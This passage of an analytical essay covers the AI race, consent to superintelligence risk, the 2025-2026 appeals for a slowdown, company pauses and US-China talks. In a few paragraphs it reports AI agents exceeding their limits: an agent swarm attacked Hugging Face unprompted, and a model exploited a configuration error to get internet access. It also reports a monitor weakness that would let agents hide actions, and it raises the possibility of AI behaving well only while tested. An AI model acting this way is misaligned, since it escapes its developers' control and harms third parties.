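Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That expectation now looks doubtful. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and also uses it to do AI research, so inspectors couldn't permit the commercial product and forbid the research tool. They would have to limit what companies do with their systems, which is harder to check than whether a secret laboratory exists.

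### How belief in a race helps to start one

Each of these arguments assumes a rival, who may be less determined than it looks. The Manhattan Project's scientists, for example, worried about a German bomb, but in November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The fear had been reasonable when the project began, but the project continued after the fear had gone. The Soviet Union, whose spies had followed the project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

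Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguishes the dangers of an actual race from those of merely talking about one. It warns that race rhetoric can start a race by encouraging each side to treat the other as an enemy and to see precautions as a handicap. In a later essay, summarised in MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of an American–Chinese race to AGI was largely a Western one, and that Chinese officials talked more about modernising the economy.

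Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They contrast this with American statements, such as a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. These statements give Chinese officials a reason to speed up, and if China does, American officials will take it as proof that they were right.

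AI makes such mistakes more likely. Governments can count missiles from a satellite, but, as Rendall and his co-authors point out, they can't count AI capabilities, and current ways of measuring them are unreliable. Each side may therefore overestimate the other's progress. Rendall and his co-authors might be wrong about China, whose government could also be racing quietly, and a cautious American planner can't ignore that possibility. But the planner should also consider how China will react to the American response.

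The same thing can happen among companies. Suppose there are five, and each will pause if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all four others will. If each company thinks every other is 90% likely to pause, it puts the chance of all four pausing at about 66%, so they all pause. At 80%, that chance falls to 41%, and nobody pauses. The companies want the same things in both cases, but a small loss of confidence in each other makes the race unavoidable for each of them.

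A company that tells the public that powerful AI is coming regardless lowers that figure. A leading developer's forecast about AI is partly an announcement of what it intends to do, and its rivals will plan accordingly. Fisher and Severini suggest that writers on the singularity should speak of a "competition explosion" as well as an intelligence explosion.

### The companies' best reply

The companies can answer that they are already in a race, not deciding whether to start one. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would hire many of its researchers and buy the chips it no longer needed. The closure might slow AI development a little, but it would not undo the previous years of competition.

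This is a strong reply, and the earlier calculation supports it by showing that a company may be right to stay even if it was wrong to enter. Suppose competition has already raised the rival's risk from 30% to 38%. If the careful company has a 40% chance of winning and its own risk is 20%, the total risk is 30.8%, slightly higher than the 30% if it had never entered. But if it leaves now and the rival's risk falls only to 36%, the total risk rises to 36%.

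Staying at the frontier also lets a company's researchers study the most capable systems, and politicians are more likely to listen to a company that builds AI than to one that gave it up. Anthropic points out that laws in California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind it pioneered. When Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, his competitors responded partly because his own company would have to slow down too.

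But the reply only supports keeping up with the most capable rivals. If the danger comes from careless rivals, a careful company can often study and sell systems about as capable as theirs without being the first to build something stronger. When it does build something stronger, its rivals become less uncertain about what is possible, and their investors have a reason to spend more. The company therefore needs an additional argument each time it takes the lead, such as that its new system will protect people against systems that others are about to release.

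The reply also depends on circumstances that can change. A company that stays in the race because its rivals are careless should want to stop if they become careful, or if a joint halt becomes possible. Anthropic's promise to delay when all its competitors have strong safety measures is a step in this direction. It resembles the conditional commitments Katzke and Futerman recommend, in which one side promises to hold back if the other does.

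However, Anthropic itself decides whether the condition for slowing down has been met, and it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each company made the same promise and waited for such evidence from the others, they might all be willing to slow down, yet none would. One company would have to let outsiders inspect its work first, or a government would have to require inspections of all of them at once.

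## The public appeals of 2025 and 2026, and who should decide

Each company says it would slow down if its rivals did. In 2025 and 2026, people inside and outside the industry asked governments to help break this deadlock. The first appeal called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it. Later ones, from the companies' own staff and from the head of Anthropic, asked only for a way to control the pace. The appeals also raised the question of who has the right to accept the danger on everyone's behalf, which the companies' calculations leave out.

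### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would not be lifted without strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably.

Both conditions have to be met. If every computer scientist came to think superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want it, the ban would stay in place. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

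According to the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The count later passed 71,000, or about one person in 115,000 worldwide. The signatories show that the worry crosses party lines, but not how common it is. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not sign, although both had signed a 2023 statement that AI might cause human extinction.

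Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's plan for AI, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. One difficulty is where the ban would begin. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A developer may not know before training a system whether it will cross that line, so a law would need something inspectors can measure in advance, such as computing power. The definition might also miss the system that matters most here. A machine that designs AI better than any person could start an intelligence explosion even if it couldn't run a hospital or argue a case in court.

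Another objection is that scientists might be unable to agree that a superintelligence is safe until somebody has built one. But engineers usually agree that a bridge is safe before anyone builds it, because they have a good theory and have tested smaller structures. The ban would allow similar work on AI, since researchers could still study weaker systems. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a clever enough machine, unlike a bridge, might recognise a test and behave well only while people are watching. If scientists never agreed, the ban would become permanent, which is what Bostrom fears.

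A law would need to specify which governments should impose the ban and what they should do about a country that ignores it. The statement specifies neither, but its stated aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush, meaning that the opponents know about each other. This could help rivals who would pause only if they expected each other to. But a novelist's signature does little to reassure those rivals, and the people whose signatures would reassure them most haven't signed.

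### What the polls measured

The Future of Life Institute also supported its case with a survey of 2,000 American adults. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, gives the result as 64% agreeing with the statement and 5% supporting the status quo. The 64% combines people who thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable with people who thought it should never be developed. The 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

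With 2,000 respondents, chance would usually move the 64% by no more than about two points, but the wording could move it much further. Few people would tell an interviewer that they want machines nobody has proved safe, and most supporters of AI would not describe their own view as "fast, unregulated development". Nearly a third of the respondents chose neither side. The answer choices also didn't mention what people might lose by waiting. Someone could sincerely agree that safety must come first, then hesitate on learning that a cure for her illness might come ten years later.

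The Pew Research Center, which is independent of the campaign, asked 5,410 American adults in August 2024 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. It found that 51% were more concerned than excited and 11% were more excited than concerned. Among about 1,000 AI experts, the figures were 15% and 47%. People can be concerned about AI in daily life without supporting a ban on superintelligence, but the gap suggests that scientists could easily be satisfied long before the public is, which would meet only one of the statement's two conditions.

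Both surveys covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people a catastrophe would kill.

### The argument from consent

Those who demand the public's consent reason roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death unless they agree.
2. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people have not agreed to it.
4. So nobody should build it until they do.

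The companies largely accept the second step. The first is harder to defend, because if it meant that everyone had to agree, one person's refusal could stop anyone from driving a car or opening an airport.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested a weaker principle. Everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test. Other people's cars endanger a pedestrian, but she also benefits from ambulances, buses and deliveries. The danger is also fairly small, since about 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, or one in every 7,000 people alive.

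A 10% chance of extinction would be about 700 times as large. Nobody could avoid it by moving to a quieter street, and there would be no survivors to compensate. No one has guaranteed that the benefits would reach the people who bear the risk, either. So a person can accept cars without every pedestrian's consent and still insist on something close to consent for superintelligence.

People have not consented to something just because they would agree to it if they understood what they stood to gain. Bostrom's calculations could be read as evidence that they would agree, but a surgeon who is certain that an operation would help a conscious patient still has to ask her first.

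Asking for consent would be pointless if superintelligence were unconditionally inevitable, but not if it will come only because a few companies build it.

### What could count as agreement

If unanimity is too much to ask, some collective decision has to take its place. The statement doesn't specify one.

Elections are the usual method, but voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, so it is hard to tell from the result what they want on any one of them. A referendum can be about AI alone, but only within one country. Even if the United States and China each held one, nearly four-fifths of humanity would have no vote.

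Treaties can cover more people, because a government can agree on behalf of all its citizens. But some governments never consult their citizens, and small countries often have little influence over what a treaty requires. A state may also sign a treaty and then violate it, as happened with the ban on biological weapons.

Most people have had little reason to think hard about superintelligence, and a citizens' assembly would give some of them the chance to do so. Organisers choose the members by lot, and experts on each side address them before they vote. Ireland set up an assembly in 2016, when its politicians could not agree on abortion. Its 99 members spent five weekends on the subject, and 64% of them recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. In 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. A worldwide assembly of 100 people discussed climate change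 in 2021, so a worldwide assembly on AI would be possible.

Such an assembly could not consent for everyone else, because nobody outside it would have authorised its members. The Irish assembly couldn't change the law either. Its recommendation led to a change because voters and parliament then approved it. An assembly is therefore better suited to finding out what people would think if they had time to consider a question than to giving permission.

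All of these methods leave a minority who said no. In the village where 60 of 100 people want a dangerous treatment, holding a vote doesn't make the treatment safer for the other 40. Many constitutions require more than a bare majority for serious and lasting changes. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It would be odd to require less for a launch that nobody could reverse.

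### People who would die waiting

The people who die during a delay did not choose it. Bostrom's patients could fairly ask why a developer needs their neighbours' permission to build, while the neighbours can stop him without asking anyone.

A government that enforces a ban does more than stand by, so it isn't quite enough to answer, as many do, that killing is worse than letting die. Someone who stops a rescuer from throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer can't claim merely to have let her drown.

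Now suppose that the man can reach the swimmer only by driving a motorboat fast through a crowd of other swimmers. It may then be right to hold him back, because he isn't entitled to save her by endangering them without their agreement. If superintelligence is as dangerous as many of its developers say, a ban is more like this second case.

The other swimmers might agree to let him try, and perhaps they should if the danger to each of them is small. The deaths caused by delay are a reason for people to consent, so the public debate should include them. Ill people should have the same vote as everyone else. These deaths are also a reason to keep any ban narrow enough to spare medical AI. People can vote on a delay again next year, but that will be too late for those who die before then.

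### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed the next large appeal, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says the world currently lacks these tools.

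The open letter from frontier lab employees does not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures and reads the letter as a request to prepare for coordination later, not to change the pace now.

A ban would require most of the same tools as a slowdown, because in either case inspectors have to know who owns the chips and what they are running. The letter could therefore make both easier, though it doesn't settle which to choose. The signers' motives might be mixed, since rules can protect leading companies from those behind them. But many signers had a financial interest in going faster, which makes their request more credible than an outsider's would be.

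Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the emerging view that progress may soon require a slowdown but no lab can risk slowing down alone. Continued progress is then inevitable from the position of a single lab, and the signers' remedy was to ask a larger agent for help.

### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei (2026) went further in September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

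He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

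Amodei saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's advice to pause late, although Amodei says pacing development does not mean halting it.

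The longer companies wait to slow down, the more sharply they have to slow down to gain an extra year. Suppose the critical level is two years away at full speed, and companies want to reach it in three. If they slow down now, they can work at two-thirds of full speed. If they wait a year, they have to work at half speed, and if they wait eighteen months, at a third.

The 2025 statement and Amodei's plan differ most when nobody can show that the next system is safe. The statement would prohibit anyone from building a superintelligence until someone can. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time, and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan doesn't start with a halt, but it could amount to one if the evaluators were strict and had the power to make companies wait.

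Amodei's plan also gives the public a smaller role than the statement, which would let the public decide whether anyone builds superintelligence at all. He writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Such a limit could cover a system specialised in designing AI, which the statement's definition of superintelligence might miss.

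Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. The first is an objection to a pause that authoritarian states don't join, and the other two concern whether a pause is desirable, so none shows that a joint halt is infeasible. He even says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

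In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, he disagrees with the signatories of the 2025 statement mainly about what is practical. Mowshowitz suspects he wouldn't, in which case he disagrees with them about what is worth risking and should defend that view without appealing to China.

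### How Altman, Zuckerberg and Trump replied

Altman had already said in July that he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. After Amodei's first essay, he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.

Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That might prevent some misuse but would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a company can use an unreleased model to design the next one.

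Trump refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman then suggested a slowdown could win the president the Nobel Peace Prize. In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb the country's AI development. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. He thinks the American lead makes it safe to slow down, but a government is unlikely to join a slowdown meant to keep it behind.

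Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, supported controls inside each company. Two weeks later he signed an accord at the White House and called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology.

### What the companies' pauses showed

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and tightened its security. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted training on 1 October. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training for a few weeks during the summer.

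So a leading company can stop training its best models without waiting for its rivals, and remain a leading company. This refutes the crudest version of the argument from competition, that nobody in a race can ever stop without losing their position. But the extra year that Amodei hopes for would be about 33 times as long as those 11 days.

OpenAI was also solving a limited problem. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. Engineers can tell roughly when they have finished such a job. But nobody knows how long it would take to learn to control a machine far more intelligent than people, so a pause for that purpose might have no obvious end.

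The pause also did not show that rivals could rely on one another. OpenAI alone decided when to resume training, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates its announcement to 23 October, three weeks after the restart. A competitor that had promised to wait as long as OpenAI did could not have relied on that announcement to learn promptly that the pause had ended.

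Outside evaluators might provide one. The day before that announcement, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Mowshowitz adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic are giving evaluators less access than they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

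Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped the model's planned October launch, after internal tests found problems with its safety and alignment and with how it handled tasks without authorisation. Shelving a finished product is expensive, so this is better evidence of restraint than a promise would be.

OpenAI had kept a faulty model from its customers, but it released a more capable one, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, within weeks of the date it had planned. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of work by AI agents, at less than a third of the cost. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

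Governments can impose pauses too. Fortune reports that before the July letter, Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted the use of finished models but not the training of new ones. Still, they show that the state could make a leading company give up revenue at short notice.

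### The White House accord

The accord Zuckerberg praised was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord fits on one page. Each company promises to monitor its models, employ a team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of its board oversee the rest.

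*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these promises as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies need not use the same auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor or method. None of the four promises limits how fast a company may advance.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord, under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies can therefore keep citing their rivals as a reason not to slow down. The outside auditors could still be useful later, since a joint slowdown would need people who already know how to inspect an AI company. The signatories also accept that it might make sense to turn the accord's promises into law.

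On the same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. The new name may make the 2025 statement harder to discuss, because if today's chatbots count as super intelligence, a call to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a call to switch them off.

In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. He has not moved towards limits since. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he said at a summit in November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that people had to be careful with it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

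### Washington and Beijing

The two governments have at least begun to talk. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A formal dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said its subjects include safety, model testing and human oversight (Mint, *US-China AI Dialogue*).

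The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the leaders' next meeting, on 19 November. Bessent said the following day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent did not expect the agreement to affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the leaders met, the United States had tightened its limits on the chips that China can use. Keeping humans in command is also a fairly small concession, since few generals want to lose control of their own weapons, whereas a joint halt to superintelligence would require both countries to give up something they want.

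As of December 2026, no two rival companies or governments had paused together under inspection, so the year's events can't show whether a joint halt would begin or last. They also don't show that one would fail, because neither government has proposed one to the other.

Talks of this kind have sometimes led to real limits, but slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles nine years later, in 1972. If the AI talks took as long, the first limits would arrive in 2035. Jack Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor several years before then.
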